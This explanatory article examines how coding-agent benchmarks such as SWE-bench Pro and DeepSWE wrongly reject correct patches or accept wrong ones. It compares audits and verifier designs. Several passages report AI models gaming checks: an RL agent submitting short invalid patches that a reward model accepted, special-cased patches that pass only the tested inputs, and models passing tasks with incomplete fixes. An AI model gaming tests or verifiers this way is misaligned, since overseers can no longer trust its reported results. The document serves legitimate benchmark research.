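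Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks have overly strict tests. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's prompt and fail-to-pass tests. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the repository but had not seen the tests or the original fix. The models rated each task from 1 to 4, where 3 means that a test accepts only one of several valid choices and 4 means that a test checks how the fix was written. Aggarwal and Hu flagged the 117 tasks (23%) that both models rated 3 or higher.

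Aggarwal and Hu measured the method's errors on 206 tasks already labeled by people or from earlier agent results. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks known to be too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. If these error rates held for the full benchmark, the missed tasks and false alarms would nearly cancel out, and correcting for both would change the share of overly strict tasks only from 23.4% to about 22.5%, or (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043). But the rates may not hold, because Aggarwal and Hu picked clear cases for the comparison. Three human reviewers had agreed on many of the strict tasks, and borderline tasks are harder to judge.

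As a separate check, Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 old patches that the 30 highest-scoring agents had written for flagged tasks and that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. After Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests, 61% of the patches passed. Some of these may still be wrong, since loosening any test can let bad patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks is good evidence that their tests reject correct work, though it doesn't measure exactly how often.

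### Two reviews of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. In July it audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, this time without limiting the review to tasks that one model had failed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

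In one review, investigator agents examined each task several times. They could open the repository, run the tests and study failed attempts, which helped them recognise when nearby code would have resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

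The engineers were stricter overall and more often found several faults in the same task. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, a difference of about 39 tasks. The reviews differed by 49 tasks in total, so much of the disagreement may have been about low coverage. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had assigned a type of fault. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the 37 flagged tasks missing from the engineers' total, unless OpenAI applied a further rule about severity or meant only the tasks that the agents also judged broken.

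OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. This figure includes low-coverage tests, so it is not the rate at which tests reject correct solutions. It also leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, because neither review examined them.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or about 56 tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing details or remembered the original code.

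OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because a failure on Pro might reflect a faulty task and a pass might reflect an incomplete solution. Both mistakes matter because OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about deploying models. It now recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the verdict for each task. Outside researchers therefore can't check its judgements or exclude the same tasks.

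### Telling the agent what the tests rely on

The simplest repair is to put the missing information in the prompt. Suppose the bill-splitter's tests call `split_bill` and expect the first people in the list to pay any leftover cents. The user's complaint could then become:

> The shares don't add up to the total. Keep the function `split_bill(total_cents, people)` and have it return a list of whole numbers, one per person. Give the leftover cents to the people at the start of the list, one each.

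The longer version gives the function's name, its signature and the rule for leftover cents. The agent still has to find the bug and get the arithmetic right.

The written requirements in SWE-bench Pro serve this purpose, and cover details such as the addresses at which a web service must respond. Deng and colleagues added an interface section with function and class names, because differences in naming were a common reason for valid solutions to be rejected. The people who wrote the requirements consulted the tests and the reference solution, and had to describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation.

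One objection is that this gives away part of the design. If the prompt for pylint-4551 specifies a function called `get_annotation` in pyreverse's `utils` file, the agent learns that the maintainers handled type hints in a separate helper and where they put it. Deciding how to divide up the work is part of programming, and the agent no longer has to do all of it. Deng and colleagues report that scores fall when they leave out the added sections, but the drop could come from agents needing help with the design, from unfair tests, or both.

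For the other two faults, changing the prompt gives away little. An agent working on sympy-18199 would learn that it has to fix three problems, which is the task itself. In the OpenLibrary prompt, "one space" would become "two spaces". The objection therefore applies mainly to overly strict tests, which a designer can often loosen instead, leaving the choice to the agent.

A complete prompt also removes ambiguity that programmers face in real work. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may need exploration first and suggest that a version without the requirements could be interesting. On the benchmark's web page, they criticise other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues, although they tested their own models with every clarification included.

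When the tests enforce a detail that the task description hides, the agent usually has nobody to ask, and it scores zero if its guess doesn't match. Ambiguity in real work is different because a programmer can ask the person who reported the bug, and a reviewer will ask them to change an unsuitable name. Measuring how well an agent handles unclear requests would require a verifier that accepts every sensible interpretation, or someone to answer the agent's questions. A strict test partly measures whether the agent can reproduce the maintainer's choices, which favours a model that remembers them from training.

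Better evidence against relying on disclosure is that people do it incompletely. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified, even though only Pro has requirements and interface sections. Those sections may still have helped, since Pro's tasks are larger and leave more to specify, and Verified was screened separately, but they clearly didn't cover everything. Longer prompts also create more opportunities for a mistake like the one about the spaces.

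How prompts are written seems to matter a great deal. Fei Ding compared several benchmarks and found that the tests checked unstated details in a third or more of the tasks when the prompts were release notes or summaries by a language model. Ding found almost no such details in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a way to limit how much prompts reveal about the solution's design. A language model writes the prompts from the commit messages, the discussion and the complete tests, without seeing the reference solution. It can therefore list what the tests need without copying the original code's structure, except where the discussion or the tests reveal it. Even so, 22.7% of the prompts were rewritten in a later review.

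Ganhotra argues that leaderboards should also disclose which interface details their tests require. Disclosure would help readers interpret a score, but the agent needs those details before it starts work.

### Checking prompts against tests automatically

A program can find many missing names without a language model. Fei Ding built one for five programming languages that traces every name, file path and fixed value a test depends on and checks whether the prompt supplies it. On examples set aside for evaluation, the program found 92.9% of the unstated details, and 89.2% of its findings were correct. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of development milestones, it found that 25 of the 98 milestones had a test that relied on a name or path the agent could neither read in the prompt nor infer. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of agents' runs, compared with 48.4% for similar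 parts without one.

This approach would catch `get_annotation` in the pylint task. It is less suited to the SymPy task, where the function already exists and the problem is which inputs it should handle. A checker can find that fault only if it understands what the prompt asks for.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove that a prompt and its tests contradict each other. One agent reads the prompt and the codebase, with the tests hidden, and writes a small program that computes what the software should return. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging them, and a third links each test to the corresponding input of the program. Lean then checks whether the program fails any of the tests. If it does, no implementation *f* can meet both the translated prompt and the translated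 tests:

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

The proof is reliable only if the translations are accurate. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of these proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious.

SpecGuard was tested on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the prompts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0% of the conflicts, including 51.1% with a proof. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and returned "inconclusive" for the rest. The highest detection rate with any model was 72.8%. SpecGuard also reported conflicts in 6.0% of the original tasks, though the audits suggest a few of these could be real. A simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the task and voted five times, raised false alarms on only 2.3% of the original tasks but cleared 39.8% of the altered ones. SpecGuard did less well on 22 conflicts from recent GitHub projects, where it detected nine, cleared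 one and was inconclusive on twelve.

SpecGuard would suit the OpenLibrary task, because one space and two spaces can't both be right. But an overly strict test usually doesn't contradict the prompt, and the reference solution may satisfy both, as with the bill-splitter test that requires 334, 333, 333. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the correct result in such cases. They identified 51 altered tests that concerned behaviour the issue didn't specify, but their system still reported a proven conflict in 32% of its runs on them. A likely reason is that the Lean program computes one answer for each input. If the prompt allows several, the agent writing the program may pick one without noticing, and the proof then shows only that the agent's answer differs from the one the test requires.

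An inconclusive result is still a useful warning. Rejecting the inconclusive tasks along with those where a conflict was detected would have caught about 92% of the altered tasks, but it would also have rejected about 24% of the unaltered ones. A team with tens of thousands of mined training tasks can probably accept that loss. For a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, it would make more sense to have someone read the inconclusive cases. The check costs about $0.26 per task.

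Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, covers more kinds of faults but offers no proofs. It gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings, and prompts it to find inconsistencies among them, citing evidence from the files. In ScienceAgentBench, a collection of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one, which several rounds of expert review had missed, the instruction asked for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script looked for drug names such as Foscarnet.

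Those 12 confirmed faults don't show how many BenchGuard missed. A better test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five language models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, for less than $15, and the best single model identified 13. The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates, so somebody had to separate the real faults from trivial remarks. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to review every finding that didn't match an expert correction. They have not yet tested the tool on tasks that involve resolving issues in a repository, where the relevant evidence may be spread over many more files.

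For those tasks, Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges is the most direct check for overly strict tests, but it works less well when the prompt is long. It flagged 78% of the 45 Pro tasks in their final evaluation that others had already repaired for strict tests, compared with 97% of the known cases from the original SWE-bench. The judges also don't have access to the repository, so they may flag a detail that an agent could have learned from nearby code.

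Even with such checks, designers can't always tell an unfair task from a difficult one. BOBA kept 575 tasks that its models had never solved, labelling them "hard but fair" because the reference solution passed and two checks found no gap in the prompt. An independent programmer working only from the prompt could provide stronger evidence. If the tests reject that programmer's correct solution, the task is unfair, even if the prompt looked clear to its author.

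## Outcome checks that do not depend on one implementation

Correct fixes for a bug may organise the code differently, but they all give the user the same result. A behavioural test checks only that result, so the designer doesn't have to tell the agent which helper function to write.

### Rewriting a test of a private helper

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose original author had changed a private helper, a function meant only for use inside the program. One agent solved the task by putting the same logic directly where the program needed it, but it failed because the hidden tests imported a name that existed only in the author's version.

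The bill-splitter can have the same fault. Suppose the maintainer's fix adds a helper called `_leftover_cents` (by Python convention, the underscore marks it as private) and the maintainer tests that helper:

```python
from billing import _leftover_cents

def test_leftover_cents():
    assert _leftover_cents(1000, 3) == 1
    assert _leftover_cents(1001, 3) == 2
```

The two basic runs reveal nothing wrong with this test, because the reference solution contains the helper and the starting codebase doesn't. A behavioural version calls `split_bill` instead, which the agent can see in the starting codebase:

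```python
from billing import split_bill

def test_split_bill():
    for total in range(1001):
        for people in range(1, 8):
            shares = split_bill(total, people)
            assert len(shares) == people
            assert all(s == int(s) for s in shares)    # whole cents
            assert sum(shares) == total
            assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The user complained only that the shares don't add up, so the last line would be unfair unless the prompt supported it. The designer therefore adds to the complaint: "No two people's shares should differ by more than a cent." The prompt still leaves open who pays the extra cents.

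Here are three patches that agents might submit:

```python
# Patch A: the first people in the list pay the spare cents
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    share, spare = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (people - spare)

# Patch B: rounds a running total, so the spare cents fall later in the list
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    return [total_cents * (i + 1) // people - total_cents * i // people
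            for i in range(people)]

# Patch C: counts the spare cents correctly but hands out only one
def _leftover_cents(total_cents, people):
    return total_cents % people

def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    shares = [total_cents // people] * people
    if _leftover_cents(total_cents, people) > 0:
        shares[0] += 1
    return shares
```

| Patch | Shares of a 1,001-cent bill | Test of the helper | Behavioural test |
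|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 334, 334, 333 | Fails, because there is no `_leftover_cents` to import | Passes |
| B (correct) | 333, 334, 334 | Fails for the same reason | Passes |
| C (wrong) | 334, 333, 333 | Passes | Fails, first on a two-cent bill for three people |

The helper test gets all three verdicts wrong. An agent is unlikely to choose the name `_leftover_cents` by chance but might remember it from training, and then a patch that still loses money would pass the test.

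### Deciding what to compare

A behavioural test needs to reach the program through an interface that every solution shares, such as an existing function, a command the user types, or a service's web address. For pylint-4551, the test could run pyreverse on a short file with type hints and look for the types in the diagram, without mentioning `get_annotation`. If a feature needs a new command or function, the prompt has to name it but can leave the implementation to the agent.

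The test then has to ignore differences that the prompt leaves open, but no others. If the prompt doesn't say who pays the spare cent, `sorted(split_bill(1000, 3)) == [333, 333, 334]` accepts any order. When a program outputs JSON, the test can parse it and compare the values, so that spacing and the order of named fields have no effect. But if the task is to put names in alphabetical order, sorting the output before the comparison would hide ordering mistakes.

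Tests that compare decimal numbers need a tolerance, because computers round decimals. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A test for exact equality would reject a solution because it added the numbers in a different order. The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding differences between valid methods and smaller than the smallest error that matters. A tolerance of 0.01% can be too loose for a bill, since it would accept a ten-cent error on $1,000.

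When a task has too many valid outputs to list, the test can check properties that every valid output must have, as the behavioural test above does for 7,007 different bills. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` is well suited to this. To check an answer *x*, the test confirms that *x* to the power *n* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. For small values of *p*, it can also try every number from 0 to *p* − 1 to confirm that the function found all the answers. The test's author doesn't need to know any of the answers in advance, and the function can use any method.

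Properties can also be too weak. If `test_split_bill` checked only the number of shares and their sum, it would pass a patch that charges the whole bill to one person. Without the line that checks for whole cents, the test would accept three shares of `1000/3` for a 1,000-cent bill, since Python adds them up to exactly 1000.0. Designers tend to notice such gaps only when they write a wrong solution and it passes.

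Task designers also need several correct solutions to check the tests against, ideally from people or models that haven't seen the reference solution or the tests. Suppose a test rejects 30% of the correct solutions that programmers might write. One solution has a 30% chance of exposing the problem, while five independent ones have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Five attempts by the same model are less useful because they may all take a similar approach.

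### DeepSWE's verifiers and Datacurve's comparison

DeepSWE applies this approach to a whole benchmark. In a talk on DeepSWE, Datacurve lists behavioural verifiers among the benchmark's main features. Engineers write the verifiers by hand, and reviewers check that each one accepts different implementations. This takes labour that automatic mining largely avoids.

Datacurve compared the verifiers in DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro on 30 tasks from each. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model read each attempt and judged whether the patch met the task's requirements. Datacurve counted a false rejection when the verifier failed a patch that the judge approved, and a false acceptance when the verifier passed a patch that the judge rejected. It reported 24.0% false rejections and 8.5% false acceptances for SWE-bench Pro, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

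Press reports disagree about what these percentages are shares of. VentureBeat writes that SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which sounds like a share of the correct solutions. The technology site Noqta writes that the benchmark graded roughly a third of trials incorrectly, which fits only if both figures are shares of all trials, so that 24.0% and 8.5% add up to 32.5%. If the first were a share of correct solutions and the second a share of incorrect ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. The denominator therefore appears to be all the trials that the judge reviewed, 789 for SWE-bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE by Noqta's count. That would mean about 189 false rejections and 67 false acceptances on SWE-bench Pro, and about eight and two on DeepSWE.

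On this reading, a correct solution on SWE-bench Pro had more than a 24% chance of being rejected. For example, if the verifier passed half of all trials, 41.5% of trials would have been correct and passed, and 24% correct but rejected. The verifier would then have rejected 37% of the correct solutions, and 17% of the solutions it passed would have been wrong.

Thirty tasks with ten configurations and three attempts should give 900 trials per benchmark, so 111 are missing for SWE-bench Pro and 165 for DeepSWE. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of trials, because one overly strict test can reject correct solutions in all 30 attempts at its task. If errors were concentrated in this way, the 24% would come from about seven tasks, and the true rate for the benchmark could plausibly be between 9% and 39%. Even 9% is far above DeepSWE's 1.1%.

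Datacurve sells coding data to AI developers, so it benefits if hand-written tasks look better than mined ones, and it was comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's. The judge was a language model, which can misread code. But random mistakes by the judge should have produced disagreements with the verifier on both benchmarks, and on DeepSWE the two disagreed in only about ten of 735 trials. A bias that affects only one benchmark is harder to rule out. For instance, the same people wrote DeepSWE's prompts and tests, and a clear prompt makes a patch easier to judge. The figure for SWE-bench Pro is at least broadly in line with OpenAI's audit, which found about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks broken.

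Outside evidence on whether DeepSWE's tests are too strict is scarce. *Auditing DeepSWE* claims that four reference solutions failed their own verifiers. This is compatible with Datacurve's 1.1%, since a random sample of 30 of the 113 tasks has about a 29% chance of containing none of the four. The comparison with SWE-bench Pro supports the conclusion that DeepSWE rejects far fewer correct solutions, but 30 tasks and one judge are not enough to establish a rate as low as 1.1%.

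### Checking a program without its source code

Tests can still depend on the source code if they call functions in it. Two newer formats avoid this by testing only the finished program.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The agent chooses the new program's language and structure. It can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the compiled file or use the internet. Hidden tests run both programs in the same way and compare what a user could observe, such as the printed text, the exit code (a number that signals success or failure) and any files the program creates. The 200 tasks include reproducing the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg.

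An agent writes these tests by trying inputs on the original program and recording the results. It then measures which lines of the original source code the tests reach and adds tests for the rest. Recorded tests can easily be too weak, so a program flags any that check only the exit code, search for a very short piece of text or accept any of several results, and the agent has to revise them. Yang and colleagues then discard any test that the original program doesn't pass consistently, and any that a dummy program passes. The median task has 770 tests. In the repositories they compared, coverage was broadly similar to that of the developers' own tests. For PHP it was 62%, against 65% for the developers' tests, and for the data tool jq both suites reached 82%.

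An agent that is unsure what a command should print can run the original program, so the prompt doesn't have to specify every behavior. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. In five tasks, the output could have depended on details such as how the program rounds numbers, but no test checked those details. Running the original is much better than relying on a bug report, although the agent still has to think of the right input to try and has to reproduce the original's bugs to match it.

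A task counts as solved only if all its tests pass. If one test in a thousand were unfair, a task with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one unfair test (1 − 0.999⁷⁷⁰). None of the nine models evaluated in May 2026 fully solved a task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A score of zero doesn't by itself show that the programs were unusable, though Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

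The format also let Yang and colleagues keep the same tests when they required agents to use a different language from the original. The two Claude Opus models did worse, while the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%.

Web applications are harder to compare automatically because two good booking sites can have completely different pages. A conventional test script must specify which button to press and how to find it in the page's code. For its web application benchmark, Vals AI chose plain-language test instructions and a browser agent instead of these scripts. The agent is a language model that looks at the page, clicks and types as a user would, and reports whether each step worked.

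*ViBench*, from the app-building company Replit and its investor Georgian, also works this way. Vaezipoor explains in *Vibe Check* that the team based its prompts on anonymised versions of apps that Replit users had built, and that people wrote the test plans. The browser agent might make a booking on a barber shop's site, and it plays a round of the party game Mafia to see whether the rules work. The plans work with any database or framework, so the team could run the same ones after a model had extended either its own app or a clean reference version. Seven of nine models did worse when extending their own. On the leaderboard in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of its tasks across 24 apps built from scratch.

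The verdict now depends on the browser agent's judgement. *ViBench* reports that its agent agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps, but errors in single steps can accumulate over a test plan. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), Vals AI's benchmark, has 964 test workflows with about ten and a half steps each. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would judge every step of a workflow that long correctly about 90% of the time if errors were independent. The choice of model matters even more. *Vibe Code Bench* compared pairs of evaluators and found that agreement on individual steps ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, so *ViBench*'s figure can't be assumed for another browser agent.

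*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep changing a web application, provides a more cautious estimate. Engineers scored 300 of its test runs as failed, partial or passed without seeing the browser agent's verdict. On the 100 tests of individual functions, their score matched the browser agent's exactly 87% of the time. Because most runs passed, chance alone would produce about 58% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The average scores were almost identical on these tests, but on integration tests, which check that features work together, the browser agent gave an average score of 0.77 and the engineers 0.72. The engineers mostly worked from the browser agent's screenshots and opened the application in only 13% of cases, so they could correct a misread page but would often have missed a fault on a page the agent never opened.

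### Grading with a model instead of tests

Browser agents at least run the program, while other graders only read the code, which spares researchers from building an environment. The simplest approach is to ask a language model to judge the code. A rubric makes the request more specific by listing the criteria to check.

*JoyFrontBench* (2026) uses rubrics to grade the visible part of web applications. It divides 100 problems into 2,596 small criteria and marks some as mandatory. A model judges whether each criterion is met and must attach evidence. An ordinary program then checks that the records are complete and the evidence is admissible, and another computes the score. The model therefore can't skip a criterion or change its weight, though it can still misjudge the evidence.

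Model judges often disagree even on questions with a factual answer. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the ProgramBench agents internet access and had nine model judges decide from each run's log whether the agent had cheated. For agents running the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks.

A learned verifier is a model trained on patches that tests have already labelled correct or incorrect. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains one that searches the repository before it decides. The verifier receives the issue, the reference solution and the agent's patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it could break. Separate agents look for the answers with read-only search commands. The verifier then scores the patch between 0 and 1, without running any code.

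In one example, an agent fixed a colour problem in the plotting library Matplotlib with a single inline condition, whereas the reference solution reorganised the code around a new variable. The agent's patch passed the tests. An older learned verifier scored it 0.035, but Dockerless checked that the fix reached both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

Zeng and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches for SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on a second set covering more languages. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model on Verified, reached 75.9% and 59.5%. OpenHands Critic, a verifier trained with rubrics, scored 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, though its makers trained it on outcomes from real use, not on this kind of comparison.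 Searching the repository seems to explain only part of Dockerless's lead, since it still reached 78.3% on Verified without any questions.

A more practical test is to use the verifier as the reward in training. Zeng and colleagues started three reinforcement learning runs from the same model, each with a different source of rewards. The table gives the share of tasks solved after training. The DeepSWE Verifier is a 2025 model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark.

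| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless comes close to test-based training, as Zeng and colleagues conclude, but there was little room for a difference because even training with real tests improved the model by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. On Verified, the gap between the two methods is two tasks out of 500. A longer training run would be a stricter check on Dockerless, since the model would have more time to find patches that Dockerless wrongly approves.

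Dockerless was more useful for selecting attempts to imitate. Training on the 4,000 attempts it ranked highest gave 60.6% on Verified, compared with 58.2% for 4,000 random ones. Running it during training also takes only about 7% of the time per attempt.

Dockerless still needs a reference solution, and it learned what counts as correct from test results. If an overly strict test rejected a good patch in the training data, Dockerless learned to reject such patches too. Some of its apparent mistakes on SWE-bench Verified may also be mistakes in the tests.

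*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) goes further and uses language models to simulate running code. The agent reads and edits real files, but when it runs a program, a model predicts what the program would print. When the agent submits its patch, another model reads the patch, the reference solution and the hidden tests, then predicts the test report and gives a verdict.

The larger version's verdicts matched real test runs on SWE-bench Verified 77% of the time. It rejected 19% of the patches that passed the real tests, and 22% of the patches it accepted had failed them. These figures imply that it accepted about 27% of all failing patches. The simulated program output was also imperfect, since an agent solved 68.4% of the tasks with real output but 60.2% with simulated output.

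Simulation nevertheless produced useful training data. A model trained to imitate 5,700 attempts from the simulated environment solved 52.2% of the tasks, and one trained on the same number of attempts from real containers solved 51.4%. Sun and colleagues then raised their main model's score from 52.0% to 55.0% using reinforcement learning with simulated rewards. When they used a reward model that judged patches without reasoning first, training broke down after about 20 steps. The agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

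SWE-World does away with the environment, but its verdicts can still depend on one implementation because its reward model is meant to predict what the hidden tests would do. If those tests import `_leftover_cents`, an accurate reward model will predict that patches A and B of the bill-splitter fail.

### Why one kind of verifier is not enough

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no single mechanism can permanently solve the verification of coding agents. A verifier is supposed to check whether the agent did what a person wanted, but intent can't be measured directly, so every verifier checks a substitute. The substitute may be good enough to guide a weak model. As the model improves, it gets better at finding patches that pass the verifier without doing what the person wanted, so the verifier has to improve too. According to the paper, this cycle is likely to continue, and a perfect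 verifier is not a realistic goal.

The breakdown in Sun and colleagues' training run fits this account, though their weaker reward model was poor from the start. How far the argument applies depends on the task. Four short assertions capture nearly everything a user could want from the bill-splitter, so a stronger model would gain little by searching for gaps, but nobody can list every way a booking site might annoy a customer.

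Different verifiers also make different mistakes. In a stable environment, behavioural tests always give the same verdict on the same patch, but they miss whatever their author didn't think of. A model judge can catch an omission that no test covers, but it may also approve a patch that would crash. It is therefore more useful for checking the tests than for replacing them. In Datacurve's comparison, an engineer would have had to read about ten disagreements between the tests and the judge for DeepSWE and about 256 for SWE-bench Pro. Reading them would show which was wrong, and a mistake by the judge would take up a few minutes of the engineer's time without changing anyone's score.

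## Tests that accept wrong solutions

A low-coverage test suite can pass the incomplete bill-splitter patch, which hands out only one spare cent when there are two. It can also pass a special-cased patch, which repairs only the inputs that the tests try. Suppose the hidden tests try two bills:

```python
def test_shares_add_up():
    assert sum(split_bill(1000, 3)) == 1000
    assert sum(split_bill(900, 3)) == 900

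# Special-cased patch: repairs one bill and leaves the bug in all others
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    if (total_cents, people) == (1000, 3):
        return [334, 333, 333]
    return [total_cents // people] * people
```

This patch and the incomplete one both pass. A third line in the test, for a bill of 1,001 cents, would reject both. An agent can write the special-cased patch without seeing the hidden tests, because maintainers often test the same example the user reported.

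*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome, in which the agent has to record the image files that belong to each album. This requires a new database column, a rescan of the music library and several other changes. The benchmark grades the task with a single test, whose only new check is that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol passed with a patch that never creates the column, so the server can't store the files it finds. Navidrome's own database tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

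In another Pro task, from OpenLibrary, the agent has to move readers' notes from one book record to another and count the notes it can't move because of a conflict. The test contains only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch reports one failure however many conflicts there are, and after any conflict it also fails to move the notes it could have moved. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the model meant to cheat, since the prompt's example mentions "one failure".

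### Evidence from before 2026

The problem is older than coding agents. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The extended version has about 80 times as many tests, according to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), and it exposed a lot of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

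SWE-bench+, a 2024 audit cited by Yao and colleagues, examined one SWE-bench agent's successful patches by hand. Excluding patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. Because the drop combines both problems, it doesn't show how much weak tests alone inflated the rate.

OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified did little about weak tests because, as *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out, it measured only whether tests reject valid patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for wrong patches among those from three systems that had passed Verified's tests. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates tests that expose differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, of 877 patches, 68 were shown to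 be wrong by running all the developers' tests instead of only those the benchmark uses. PatchDiff found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had missed.

*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found 26 tasks in Verified, about 5% of the benchmark, whose original tests were insufficient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function called `PolyFit` that had to handle missing data. The test covered only the case where both coordinates had missing values, so an incorrect patch from an IBM agent passed. *UTBoost* also found mistakes in the program that reads the test output. Correcting them changed the verdicts on 79 patches for Verified, so a wrong patch can be accepted even when the tests are adequate.

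*RoboBugBench* cites a much higher figure, a finding that 77% of the tasks in Verified accept at least one incorrect patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict UTBoost's 5%, because trying more wrong patches on a task makes it more likely that one will pass. These percentages therefore mean little unless we know how many patches were tried and who wrote them.

### Running a patch against the reference solution

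Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. It can find a fault that no existing test covers, and nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applies it to patches that have already passed a task's tests:

1. Compare the text of the patch with the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the patch is the reference solution and there is nothing more to check.
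2. Have a language model write a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and mark the inputs that the issue describes.
3. Run the script twice on the reference solution. Discard any input whose result changes between the two runs, for instance because it depends on the time or a random number.
4. Run the script on the patch and compare the results. Separate differences on inputs that the issue describes from differences on other inputs.

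The bill-splitter shows why a difference doesn't prove a fault. Patch B, the correct solution from the previous section that rounds a running total, behaves differently from the reference solution more often than the incomplete patch does:

| Bill | Reference solution | Patch B (correct) | Incomplete patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cents, 3 people | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 |
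| 1,000 cents, 3 people | 334, 333, 333 | 333, 333, 334 | 334, 333, 333 |
| 1,001 cents, 3 people | 334, 334, 333 | 333, 334, 334 | 334, 333, 333 |

It helps to separate the inputs that the issue describes from those it doesn't, but that wouldn't show patch B is correct, because it differs from the reference solution on the kind of bill the user complained about. Someone still has to decide whether the instruction requires the reference solution's answer.

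Yao and colleagues express this with three sets. Let *T* be the behaviour that the tests check, *P* the behaviour that the prompt requires, and *G* everything that the reference solution does. In a well-made task,

*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*.

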